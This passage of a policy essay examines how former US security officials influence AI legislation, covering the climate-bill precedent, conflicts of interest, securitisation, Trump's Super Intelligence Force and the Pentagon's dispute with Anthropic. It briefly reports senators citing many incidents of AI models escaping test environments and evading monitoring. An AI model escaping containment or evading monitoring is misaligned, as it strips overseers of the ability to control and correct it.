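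Motta et al. and Golby et al. both think that surprising endorsements have more effect. The military has a conservative reputation, so a retired officer who supports new duties on business may be more persuasive than one who opposes them. Easterly, Neuberger and Sherwood-Randall have less of this advantage. Republican voters may discount their views because they held senior posts under President Biden, though how persuasive they are doesn't show whether they are right.

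### The generals and the climate bills

The closest precedent for former officers' support of civilian AI law is their campaign on climate change. In 2007 the think tank CNA published a study with a Military Advisory Board of about a dozen retired admirals and generals. The board warned that climate change was a serious threat to American security and a "threat multiplier" in unstable regions. It argued that drought and rising seas would weaken poor states, and that the United States might have to send troops more often to help restore order.

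Gordon Sullivan, a former Army chief of staff, chaired the board. Sullivan (2007) told a House committee that April, in *Testimony of General Gordon R. Sullivan, USA (Ret.)*, that he had joined the board as a sceptic and changed his mind after listening to leaders from science, business and government. His change of mind made a good story, but his belief that the climate was changing came from the scientists and added nothing to their evidence. His own experience was more relevant to what failing states would demand of an army. In September, in *Testimony Before the U.S. House of Representatives Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight*, he drew on it more directly to argue that leaders have to act before they are certain. That is a fair point about decisions in general, but legislators cannot work out from it which decision to make.

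The board was also careful about what it asked for. It wanted the country to take a stronger role in stabilising the climate, but three of its five recommendations were about defence strategy, the Pentagon's energy use and the risk to military bases. The one bill Sullivan endorsed in April would have authorised an intelligence estimate of the security effects of climate change but would not have limited emissions.

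Campaigners used the generals' case to argue for much stronger measures. John Warner, a Republican senator who saw global warming as a national security issue, worked with Joseph Lieberman on a bill to limit emissions. *Sen. Warner and the Generals on Climate* (MacLeod, 2007), written for an environmental group that supported the bill, drew attention to the connection between Warner's position and the generals'. In 2009 Sherri Goodman, a former Pentagon official, quoted General Anthony Zinni to Congress on the military consequences of failing to cut emissions. According to Inside Climate News' *12 Generals, Admirals Speak Truth to Congress on Climate*, the previous Congress had not seriously debated climate legislation. An article republished by the American Security Project describes the veterans' group VoteVets lobbying senators from Arkansas, Montana, Pennsylvania and Florida, and scores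 of retired officers joining the boards of energy security organisations.

In June 2009, the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions (National Geographic, 2010), but the Senate never passed a matching one. In *The Securitisation of Climate Change in the United States*, von Lucke (2015) concludes that the security argument partly bridged the divide between conservatives and liberals and led to extensive planning in the defence sector, but did not substantially change the country's reluctance to accept binding cuts.

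Congress was more willing to give instructions to the Pentagon. In October 2007 the Senate passed a defence bill with a section on how climate change would affect the department's facilities, capabilities and missions. Siegel (2007), in *Defense bill climate change language*, noted that the House had approved apparently identical wording in May, a month after the board's report. Motta and colleagues note that the defence authorisation act for 2018 ordered the department to identify the ten bases most at risk. This order closely resembles one of the board's recommendations from a decade earlier, although floods at several bases had since provided another reason for it.

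The generals should not be blamed for the failure of the emissions bill, but its failure does not show that they had no effect. The Center for American Progress's *Anatomy of a Senate Climate Bill Death* gives unemployment as one major cause. Unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, and industry groups warned that the bill would destroy jobs. Von Lucke adds that Democratic senators from states dependent on coal, oil or manufacturing repeatedly voted against climate laws. A few retired officers could hardly have offset these pressures, and we cannot know how the vote would have gone without them.

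This precedent is discouraging for AI because it shows that lawmakers can accept that something threatens national security and respond only with instructions to the armed forces, without regulating private companies. Congress could do the same with AI by passing rules for the Pentagon's own systems. But a cap on emissions would have raised energy costs throughout the economy, while frontier AI laws place duties on a handful of very large developers. Three states have already enacted such laws.

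### Trust in a non-partisan military

Some scholars think retired officers should stay out of politics, however well they understand the subject. In 2012, Golby and colleagues made this argument about presidential elections. Campaigns want a retired general's support because he seems to speak for the armed forces, even if he insists that he speaks only for himself. If the public comes to see the military as belonging to one party, supporters of the other party may lose confidence in it, and a new president may distrust its advice. AFPC, a foreign policy think tank, cites research by Feaver and Golby showing that the public does not distinguish well between retired and serving officers.

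The direct evidence of harm is slight. In the 2012 experiment, 77 per cent of respondents had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, whether or not they had read about an endorsement. Respondents who had read about one were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to attribute a bad quality, such as violence or racism, to most members of the military. Golby and colleagues point out that a single sentence produced this effect and that years of repetition might do more damage. Richard Danzig, who organised retired officers' support for Obama in 2008, told them he had seen no effect on trust between political appointees and serving officers. He had reason to play down the problem, though he said he had reservations about the practice.

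The usual reply is that an officer's advice on policy, such as support for a bill on AI testing, differs from support for a presidential candidate, which takes sides on who should command the armed forces. Those forces have to serve whoever wins. The Pentagon's rules on political activity make a similar distinction, and Mullen's conduct is consistent with it. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he called for an end to candidate endorsements by retired senior officers, and in retirement he signed the statement on superintelligence.

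The reply works well as long as the policy does not belong to one party. It helps that the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both. But if Republicans in Congress adopt Trump's dismissive view of the danger, a general who endorses a safety law will look much more partisan than Shanahan did in 2024. AFPC also reports Feaver and Golby's finding that linking the military to controversial policies affects public trust in it, so the risk is not confined to elections. However, only a few retired officers have spoken about AI laws, while more than a thousand endorsed presidential candidates between 2004 and 2016.

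The objection is weak when applied to civilians. Weber, Rice and Sherwood-Randall held political appointments, and nobody expects them to be as neutral as the armed forces. If they sound partisan, they mainly damage their own credibility.

In their 2013 study, Golby and colleagues recommended more congressional oversight and public testimony, so that serving officers could explain their advice on the use of force in full rather than keep quiet about it. Former officials who support an AI bill could also testify, which would make their support better evidence. A committee can ask a witness what she knows at first hand, who invited her and which clauses she has read. Sherwood-Randall's answer to Goldsmith's question about lone attackers was more careful than her remark about a laptop. Nobody asked Shanahan or Weber such a question in the exchange over SB 1047.

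## Employers, funders and conflicts of interest

A committee questioning a former official about an AI bill can also ask who pays her. Few former officials in this debate have fully retired. They work for institutes, campaign groups, consultancies and AI companies, some of which would gain or lose a good deal from the laws being debated. Legislators can seldom check what a former official tells them about weapons or foreign spies, so they have to rely on her judgement and need to know what might be influencing it.

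### What a conflict of interest is

A former official has a conflict of interest when other people rely on her to judge a question on its merits and she stands to gain or lose personally from her answer. The stake may be a salary, shares, a client or an elected office. The conflict exists whatever her motives, so she can have one and still be honest and right.

Suppose a retired general owns shares in a company that would have to pay for yearly audits under a new bill. If he writes to the governor as a retired general to oppose the bill, he has a conflict of interest. The governor may not know about the shares, but would know whose view the letter expressed if the company sent it under its own name.

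People often confuse a conflict with other kinds of tie:

- **Shared conviction.** An official who already fears AI may join a group that fears it too. The group pays her to spread her view, but its money did not produce the view.
- **Past employment.** Someone who once worked for Amazon may still think like a colleague, but has little to lose there now unless she kept shares or hopes to return.
- **An employer's general viewpoint.** A free-market think tank will mostly hire people who dislike regulation. One of its analysts has a conflict only if her pay or post would suffer when she reached the other conclusion.

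Ties to any employer or funder can turn into a conflict of interest. A campaigner who joined out of conviction may later change her mind and find that she would lose her job if she said so. A useful question is therefore what a former official would lose by saying the opposite.

### Where former officials work

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Such a commission has unusual influence because legislators have asked for its advice and can copy its proposals into a bill. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was the vice-chair. Other members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sell computing services to the government. These executives had a conflict of interest because the commission's final report in 2021 urged Congress to spend much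 more on AI, and their companies could profit from that spending. However, Congress had wanted members who knew the industry, and their employers were public knowledge.

The commission closed in 2021, but some of its staff carried on elsewhere. When the Washington AI Network (2024) interviewed Ylli Bajraktari, who had headed the commission, he was running the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded.

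Research institutes influence policy more slowly, by publishing studies that officials cite and employing people between government jobs. Jason Matheny sat on the commission and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University before he became president of RAND. CSET started with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. RAND gets most of its money from federal agencies, including the armed forces.

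These funders have views on AI but would not obviously gain or lose money from a testing law, so the institutes' ties to them suggest a general viewpoint more than a conflict of interest. RAND also published an exercise on biological attacks whose results did not support its own president's warning, which is some evidence of independence.

#### Carson and Beall

Advocacy groups ask for laws openly. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma and former general counsel of the Army, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) with the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend in late 2023 and was still its president in the summer of 2026. The post lets him return to legislators after a defeat. MacKenzie describes in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* how Carson wrote to Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto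 the bill, and urged them to pass the whistleblower protections they had said they supported.

*Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), names the group's main donors, including Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving, and Carson and his wife. Open Philanthropy recorded a grant to ARI of $3 million over two years, made out of concern about the risks of advanced AI. ARI says it accepts nothing from for-profit corporations or foreign entities. Carson's gifts to his own organisation suggest that he believes in its work, but ARI's letters are not neutral advice.

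Mark Beall was the first director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Jack Shanahan first led. He has also worked for Amazon Web Services and co-founded Gladstone AI, a consultancy that the State Department commissioned to report on the national security risks of AI. Beall co-wrote the report, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*. He now heads the AI Policy Network. He and Carson signed a 2026 letter on autonomous weapons.

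Beall no longer works at Amazon, and his time there has not made him an opponent of regulation. His stake in Gladstone was a possible conflict of interest while he was advising the State Department, because a consultancy on AI risk can expect more work if governments become more worried about AI. Thunderbird School of Global Management's page *Mark Beall* still lists him as Gladstone's chief executive, though VentureBeat was already calling him its "then-CEO" when the report came out in 2024. Official biographies are often out of date, so a reporter should confirm a person's employer before describing the tie.

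The AI Policy Network is a social welfare organisation, a type of non-profit that can lobby much more freely than a charity. In a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors, it said that Beall had briefed the House Democratic Caucus on superintelligence and that Representative Ted Lieu had shared his post about the event. Lieu later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, but there is no evidence that the briefing led to the bill. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*, which compiles lobbying filings, shows $130,000 in lobbying spending across four reports. The filings do not identify the network's donors.

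The network also has a sister organisation, the AI Policy Institute, which says that Daniel Colson founded and directs both. The institute is a charity that polls the public about AI. Its Manifund appeal gives a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026 and lists an article Beall co-wrote among its achievements. A legislator who receives a poll from the institute and a visit from the network is therefore hearing from closely connected people.

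#### Company boards and councils

A company director has more direct power over AI than someone who writes to Congress. When Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, he also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which the board had formed a few weeks earlier to advise it on critical safety and security decisions across the company's projects (OpenAI, 2024). Directors owe legal duties to the organisation they govern, so an OpenAI director who comments publicly on a law that would bind the company has a conflict of interest, even if he is trying to be fair.

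Nakasone is also the founding director of Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Defense, a research professor and an adviser to the chancellor, according to the university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024). If he wrote about AI law as a Vanderbilt professor while on OpenAI's board, readers would need to know about the board seat. His public remarks on AI security have so far been too general for this to matter much.

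Advisory councils are looser arrangements because their members usually have no vote. Anthropic set up a council on national security and the public sector in August 2025. Its original members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary (not the Jack Shanahan who endorsed SB 1047). The members advise the company on working with government, and their careers give it some credibility. If a council member supports a bill that Anthropic also supports, legislators should ask whether the company pays that member for advice.

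### Money on both sides

AI companies and their investors have begun to spend heavily on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (September 2026) put their contributions to political groups before the midterms at more than $180 million. But the donors want different things, and some of the groups they fund have campaigned against each other.

Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given the group $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, which has invested in OpenAI, together gave $50 million. Investors have a clear financial interest, since a law that delays new models could reduce profits. OpenAI described the Brockmans' gift as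 personal, and the group says it wants a strong national framework.

Public First Action, which Carson co-founded, supports stricter oversight. It does not disclose its donors, but Anthropic disclosed a gift of $20 million. A spokesman said the group could use that money only to educate the public, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Carson said that employees of OpenAI and Google had also contributed. The News International's *AI safety advocate Brad Carson weighs White House run in 2028* reported by November that his political network had received $40 million from Anthropic and $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

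ARI's promise to refuse corporate money can be true and still give an incomplete picture of Carson's backing. Anthropic, whose gifts are part of that backing, has an interest in which safety law Congress passes. A large developer can afford to comply with rules that a smaller rival cannot, and Anthropic's own draft bill would override some state laws. Still, its gifts are not obviously selfish, because it would have to obey the laws that Carson's groups want.

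Carson was also considering a run for president in 2028, with encouragement from wealthy donors who worry about AI. If he runs, these donors will be supporting his career as well as his cause, and he will have more to lose by changing his mind about AI. Voters expect candidates to have such interests, but a legislator who treats him mainly as a former Army lawyer might overlook them.

Dan Driscoll left his post as secretary of the Army in September 2026 and joined OpenAI in November, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns to Ex-Army Secretary for Cybersecurity Counsel* (2026). OpenAI wants him to advise on national security uses of AI and to help its staff understand what security institutions need. The cooling-off rules for lobbying the Defense Department would not prevent him from speaking to Congress about a civilian AI bill. If he did, he would have a conflict of interest, because he works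 for a company the bill would regulate.

An ordinary defence contractor's interest in these laws is harder to infer. A firm that builds military software on a commercial model might object to a test that delays the model, but it also has reason to avoid supplying the armed forces with a model that its developer cannot control. A signatory affiliated with a contractor may therefore have a stake in the law, but the affiliation alone does not show whether that stake is a reason to support or oppose it.

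### The 2021 letter on technology antitrust

Former officials had already argued on security grounds against regulating technology companies in a dispute over antitrust law. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved six bills aimed at the market power of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. On 15 September twelve former national security officials wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House. *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (Axios, 2021) listed all the signers, who included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence.

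The former national security officials argued that breaking up American companies, while leaving Chinese ones such as Huawei and Alibaba alone, could slow innovation and cause the United States to lose its technological edge. The Hill's *Former national security officials warn antitrust bills could help China* reported that they wanted "more deliberate analysis" before Congress went ahead. They did not ask Congress to reject the bills outright.

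#### What the press established about the signers

Axios reported that several signers had joined the boards of organisations that received money from technology firms such as Google and Amazon, or did work for them. It did not name the organisations or give amounts. The Internet Accountability Project, an advocacy group, pointed out that Coats was a senior policy adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, which had represented Google before the House antitrust subcommittee (The Western Journal's *Internet Watchdog Says Ex-Intelligence Community Officials Are Echoing Big Tech Talking Points*). Five other advocacy groups, led by the American Economic Liberties Project (2021), told Congress in October that the signers had "financial and other direct ties" to the companies, but did not list any.

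This evidence points to possible conflicts of interest for several of the twelve, which is less than the advocacy groups claimed. A board seat at an organisation Google funds gives a signer an indirect stake, and its importance depends on how much Google gives and whether the signer is paid. Coats's tie would matter more if he had worked on Google's business or shared in the fees.

The signers also gave readers little help in judging this. The copy that TechNet, a technology trade group, later circulated lists Coats as a former intelligence director and former senator but doesn't mention the law firm. Admiral James Foggo's entry includes a current fellowship, so the list had room for current affiliations.

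#### The replies

Representative David Cicilline, the Democrat who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, answered that Facebook and Google had long used the same arguments to avoid regulation. This is a reason for suspicion, but companies can be right about their own industry. A more damaging objection, made by Axios, was that the signers had ignored Beijing's own crackdown on its technology companies, including a reported plan to break up the payments app Alipay. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution also pointed to China's regulation of its platforms, according to the News Media Alliance's *Intelligence Officials Express Concern Over Big Tech Breakup*. If both governments were restraining their largest companies, the American bills would not have given China a clear advantage.

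The advocacy groups also argued that relying on a few dominant firms gives foreign spies a few very valuable targets. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that monopolies have little reason to innovate. A legislator could weigh these replies without knowing who paid the signers. Some of the people repeating the replies also had interests, including the News Media Alliance, which represents publishers that compete with Google and Facebook for advertising.

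Former homeland security secretaries Tom Ridge and Janet Napolitano supported the bills, arguing that more competition would push companies to improve their security, and Ridge called the opponents' security claims "a pretext" (Washington Examiner's *National security bigwigs split over bills targeting Amazon, Apple, and Google* (2022)). Legislators should have asked these supporters about their clients as well.

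#### The payments to O'Brien's firm

A better-documented conflict concerns a separate 2022 letter. Robert O'Brien, John Ratcliffe and Brian Cavanaugh, who had all worked on national security under Trump, warned congressional leaders that China would welcome action against American technology companies. Fang (2024), in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*, found from tax filings that the Computer & Communications Industry Association had paid O'Brien's firm, American Global Strategies, at least $1,012,500. The association represented Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, and defeating one of the two antitrust bills at issue was among its priorities. The three men did not mention the payments in their letter, and the firm did not answer Fang's questions.

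In April 2022 O'Brien told the *Washington Examiner* that none of his clients were Big Tech companies. That may have been literally true if his client was their trade association, but few readers would have read the statement so narrowly. Fang writes that all three men received industry money, although the payment he itemises went to the firm.

Both organisations now want Congress to override some state AI laws, at least temporarily. The earlier payments concerned antitrust and are not evidence that anyone paid for the firm's paper on AI, but they give readers good reason to ask who the firm's clients are now.

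### Questions to ask about a letter

The antitrust letters suggest some questions that a legislator or reporter can put to the organisers of any letter, including one that supports AI safety law:

1. **Who drafted it?** In April 2022 another group of former officials asked Congress to send the antitrust bills to its security committees for review. Paul, Weiss (2022), a large law firm, announced that its partner Jeh Johnson, a former homeland security secretary, had drafted the letter with others. A legislator could then ask whether the firm represented any of the platforms. If a company or campaign group wrote the first draft, the signers may have contributed little beyond their names.
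2. **Whom did the organisers ask, and who refused?** Two names prove little if many others refused, and anyone who read the text and declined is worth telephoning.
3. **Who pays the signers?** The question should cover salaries, consulting fees, shares and board seats, and also their employers' clients and donors. O'Brien's answer shows why it has to mention trade associations by name. For someone like Carson, it should extend to every group he runs.
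4. **What did they disclose?** A reporter can compare the titles under a letter with the signers' current biographies. Carson and Beall gave both their present and former posts in their letter on autonomous weapons (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*), and Buchanan's article with Ball disclosed his work for Anthropic. A list of former titles alone leaves out the information a reader most needs to judge a conflict.

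## What changes when AI becomes a security matter

A former official with no financial interest in a bill can still affect who ends up in charge of AI. Legislators who see AI mainly as a threat to the nation may leave it to defence and intelligence agencies, which work largely in secret and answer to the president. Most former officials who warn about AI want Congress to pass a law, but a president can use their warnings to justify acting without Congress or to argue that safety rules would endanger the country.

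### What securitisation means

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard theory of this process, securitisation, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker claims that something threatens the survival of a state, or of something else people value. Securitisation succeeds only if the audience accepts this claim, which allows the speaker to take exceptional measures that break the normal rules.

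Suppose a president says that a foreign power could use imported equipment to shut down the electricity grid, and bans the equipment overnight without giving the importers a hearing. If Congress and the courts let the ban stand, the president has securitised the equipment. A senator who describes the same danger and introduces a bill that goes through hearings and a vote has only made a security argument, because the bill follows the usual rules.

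Securitisation theory describes how people come to treat something as a threat, whether or not the threat is real. Buzan and his colleagues thought that a speaker with authority was more likely to convince people of a threat, which helps explain why campaigners want generals' support. Buzan's group generally regarded securitisation as a failure of normal politics. That seems too strong as a rule, since a government facing a real and fast-moving danger may be right to skip some of the usual steps.

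By this standard, few of the requests from former officials amount to securitisation. Weber, Easterly and Sherwood-Randall all describe grave dangers, but they support laws that a legislature can debate and repeal and courts can review. The superintelligence statement that Mullen and Rice signed comes closer, because it calls for a ban and its preamble mentions human extinction. But under the statement, the ban could be lifted only with public support, so the decision would remain political.

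American politicians have also heard both that AI itself could cause a catastrophe and that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, issued in October 2024, warned that giving up the lead would "greatly harm American national security" and weaken safety and human rights worldwide. Trump's officials say much the same about the lead, and they conclude that the government should regulate less. Persuading Congress that AI is a security matter therefore does not necessarily persuade it to pass a safety law.

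### A wartime law and a renamed institute

In October 2023, no law passed by Congress required AI companies to report to the government, so President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. His Executive Order 14110 required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which is a precedent for the separate biological threshold that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose.

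The duty to report was mild, so the order is at most a weak case of securitisation. But Biden had used a defence power to place duties on civilian companies without a vote, so Trump could revoke the order on his own, and he did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. California's SB 53, by contrast, will last until the legislature repeals it or a court or Congress overrides it. It also makes developers publish their safety protocols, whereas under Biden's order they reported to the government and the public saw little.

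In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, but the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and set up a team with the Home Office to study the criminal misuse of AI. The institute had concentrated on severe risks from the start, so the practical change was probably small. The renaming did not change the law, and the institute, which had no power to regulate companies, gained none.

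### The Super Intelligence Force

The clearest institutional change in the United States came on 4 October 2026, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Clayton had been intelligence chief for only two months and has never worked in the technology industry. He was previously a Wall Street lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a federal prosecutor.

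The term "Super Intelligence" can mislead because Trump uses it for systems that already exist, whereas the people who want to ban superintelligence mostly mean something nobody has built. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that he signed an order on 29 September telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications where the law allows. The order also asks for a proposed federal definition. If Congress adopted a broad one, a ban on superintelligence could appear to cover ordinary chatbots, which would make the ban much easier to oppose.

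#### What the force is for

The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its charter, as the *Wall Street Journal* described it, gives it 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the *Journal*'s account, adds that the force will review how the government learns about hacks, breaches and other incidents. It will then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", while leaving industry mainly responsible for managing the risks.

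Its three vice-chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Michael doubted that regulation could have stopped the Hugging Face incident. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice will take part from outside the government. Trump also wants the force to reach out to consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

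On CNBC a few days before his appointment, Clayton called superintelligence "a national security issue" and rejected a pause because other countries would carry on. He thought existing consumer-protection and product-liability law, along with the Justice Department and other agencies, could deal with the harms. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* also quotes him comparing AI with his own work at the SEC and with aviation, where he said the country had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time".

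These comparisons support stronger regulation than his task force is considering. A federal agency must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it, and can ground a plane. The SEC could take companies to court, and during Clayton's time there it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and won over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. No federal body has comparable statutory duties for the safety of frontier models.

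Clayton also told the *Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", because being first would help the country deal with the other risks. He thus adopts the second claim about the threat, the one about losing the lead, and this leads him to trust the companies. Choosing an intelligence chief looks like securitisation, but the force has so far taken no exceptional measures against anyone.

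#### The senators' letter and the results so far

On 13 October Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked Clayton and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, for a broader approach. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, and Rounds is a Republican who chairs an armed services subcommittee on cybersecurity. The senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or otherwise behaved unexpectedly. That figure presumably includes many minor events, but it makes the Hugging Face attack look less like a freak accident.

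Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked for a national response based on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted more money and technical staff for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. They also wanted the Energy Department and its laboratories to be able to test models for serious national security risks, and qualified outside testers to add to that work. Their plan would leave most of the work with civilian scientific bodies, even though they addressed it to the head of the intelligence agencies.

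By early December, there was no public sign that the letter had changed the force's plans. The force did not appear to have reported yet. If its 120 days began with Trump's announcement, it has until about 1 February 2027.

The Justice Department moved faster, setting up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October to act as its contact with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the new task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It also takes over the work of an AI task force announced in January 2026, apparently the one Trump had ordered to sue states over their AI laws. A state that passes a safety law on security grounds could therefore face a federal lawsuit from a body that also cites security.

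### What the government gains and what others lose

Supporters of a security approach expect it to bring urgency, secret knowledge and agreement between the parties. It has been faster than legislation. Trump created Clayton's force five days after the White House accord with the AI companies, while Congress had spent months on bills without passing one. But speed is useful only if the government then acts on the danger, and the force will start by producing a report.

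The case for secret knowledge is stronger. Representative Gottheimer wants the National Security Agency to test models because outside organisations lack the necessary clearances. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, directs the security agencies to develop standard tests for the AI they use themselves, set up a test range, and help willing companies protect their models, for instance by sharing intelligence about threats and helping to vet staff. A company trying to stop a foreign spy service from stealing its model weights, the kind of theft Weber warned about, would probably find that help more useful than another published safety plan.

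Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, welcomed much of the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He points out that the government depends on AI it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". It therefore uses its contracts to demand systems that are reliable, secure and possible to stop. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that every AI system they adopt is "controllable", meaning that they can monitor it and correct it when needed. No federal law requires developers to meet this standard for models they sell to the public, and Trump has opposed binding rules that might impose it.

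The parties also agree on some points. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defence, wrote alongside Nguyen that the memorandum differed less from Biden's than its language suggested. He noted that experts from both parties had long wanted human commanders to remain accountable for what AI does. Cantwell and Rounds are another example of agreement between the parties. But all of them were discussing the government's own systems or its capacity to test models. The climate campaign's clearest results were likewise instructions to the Pentagon.

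Secrecy is the most direct drawback. Trump's memorandum called for a classified annex, and the agencies will publish their testing methods only "where appropriate". Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of the questions that reveal a model's knowledge of weapons would help people who want to do harm. But if the government kept the results secret too, customers and legislators could not tell whether a model had passed because it was safe or because officials wanted it released quickly.

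Horowitz worries more about power. He writes that accountability within the chain of command works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and that the White House had shown for eighteen months that it believed "executive power has no constraints". Nguyen is more hopeful about the memorandum, but he also thinks Congress should set the limits on AI in national security, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, so that the president does not decide them alone.

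Everyday harms can also get less attention, which was one of Representative Lofgren's complaints about SB 1047. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*, an article about people who may lose their jobs, calls Clayton's task of planning for "SI-enabled threats" a fine starting place. The evidence that security concerns displace everyday ones is mixed. The British institute ruled out a focus on bias, but American states passed well over a hundred AI laws in 2025, many of them on everyday subjects. Clayton's force includes the head of a consumer-protection agency, which gives consumers some representation, but a task force that looks for hacks and foreign misuse is still unlikely to notice a biased hiring program.

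### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is the hardest case to explain for anyone who trusts security agencies with power over AI companies. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. In February, Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and Hegseth announced on social media that he was labelling it a supply-chain risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) dates his formal determination to 3 March.

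Cancelling the contract would have ended only the Pentagon's own purchases. The label also allows the Pentagon to stop other contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. A company that builds logistics software for the Army, for example, might have to remove Claude from it.

This fits all four parts of the theory better than anything else in the debate. Hegseth was the speaker. The threat was that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. The exceptional measure was to take a power that Congress had created to counter sabotage and apply it, with immediate effect, to an American company in a contract dispute. It is less clear whether the audience accepted his claim, because former officials and two courts gave different answers.

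#### The letter to Congress

More than two dozen former officials, technology policy figures and academics objected in a letter to the House and Senate armed services committees. They sent it after Hegseth's post but before the company had received formal notice. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics* lists signatories including Michael Hayden, a former CIA director; Donald Arthur, a retired vice admiral; and Diana Banks Thompson, a former deputy assistant secretary of defence. The law professor Lawrence Lessig and Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union, also signed.

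The signers called the label an "inappropriate use of executive authority". They argued that Congress had intended such designations for companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow", not for an open dispute with an American supplier, and warned that no serious investor could build a business in a market where this might happen. Former officials were using against the Pentagon an argument about competitiveness similar to the one opponents of safety laws make.

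The signers also defended Anthropic's limits on their merits, writing that a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons was "consistent with the laws of armed conflict" and that a ban on mass domestic surveillance was grounded in the Fourth Amendment. The first claim does not show that the law requires such a ban, and no treaty specifically forbids these weapons. If the law already ruled out everything Anthropic feared, the Pentagon's promise to obey it would have settled the matter. The signers' request that Congress write clear rules on both subjects was therefore more important than their legal argument. Such rules would have defined "lawful" for the Pentagon and its suppliers.

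#### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) compares the two rulings.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
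| Result | For Anthropic, August 2026 | For the government, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Must the company have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was the failed contract talks |

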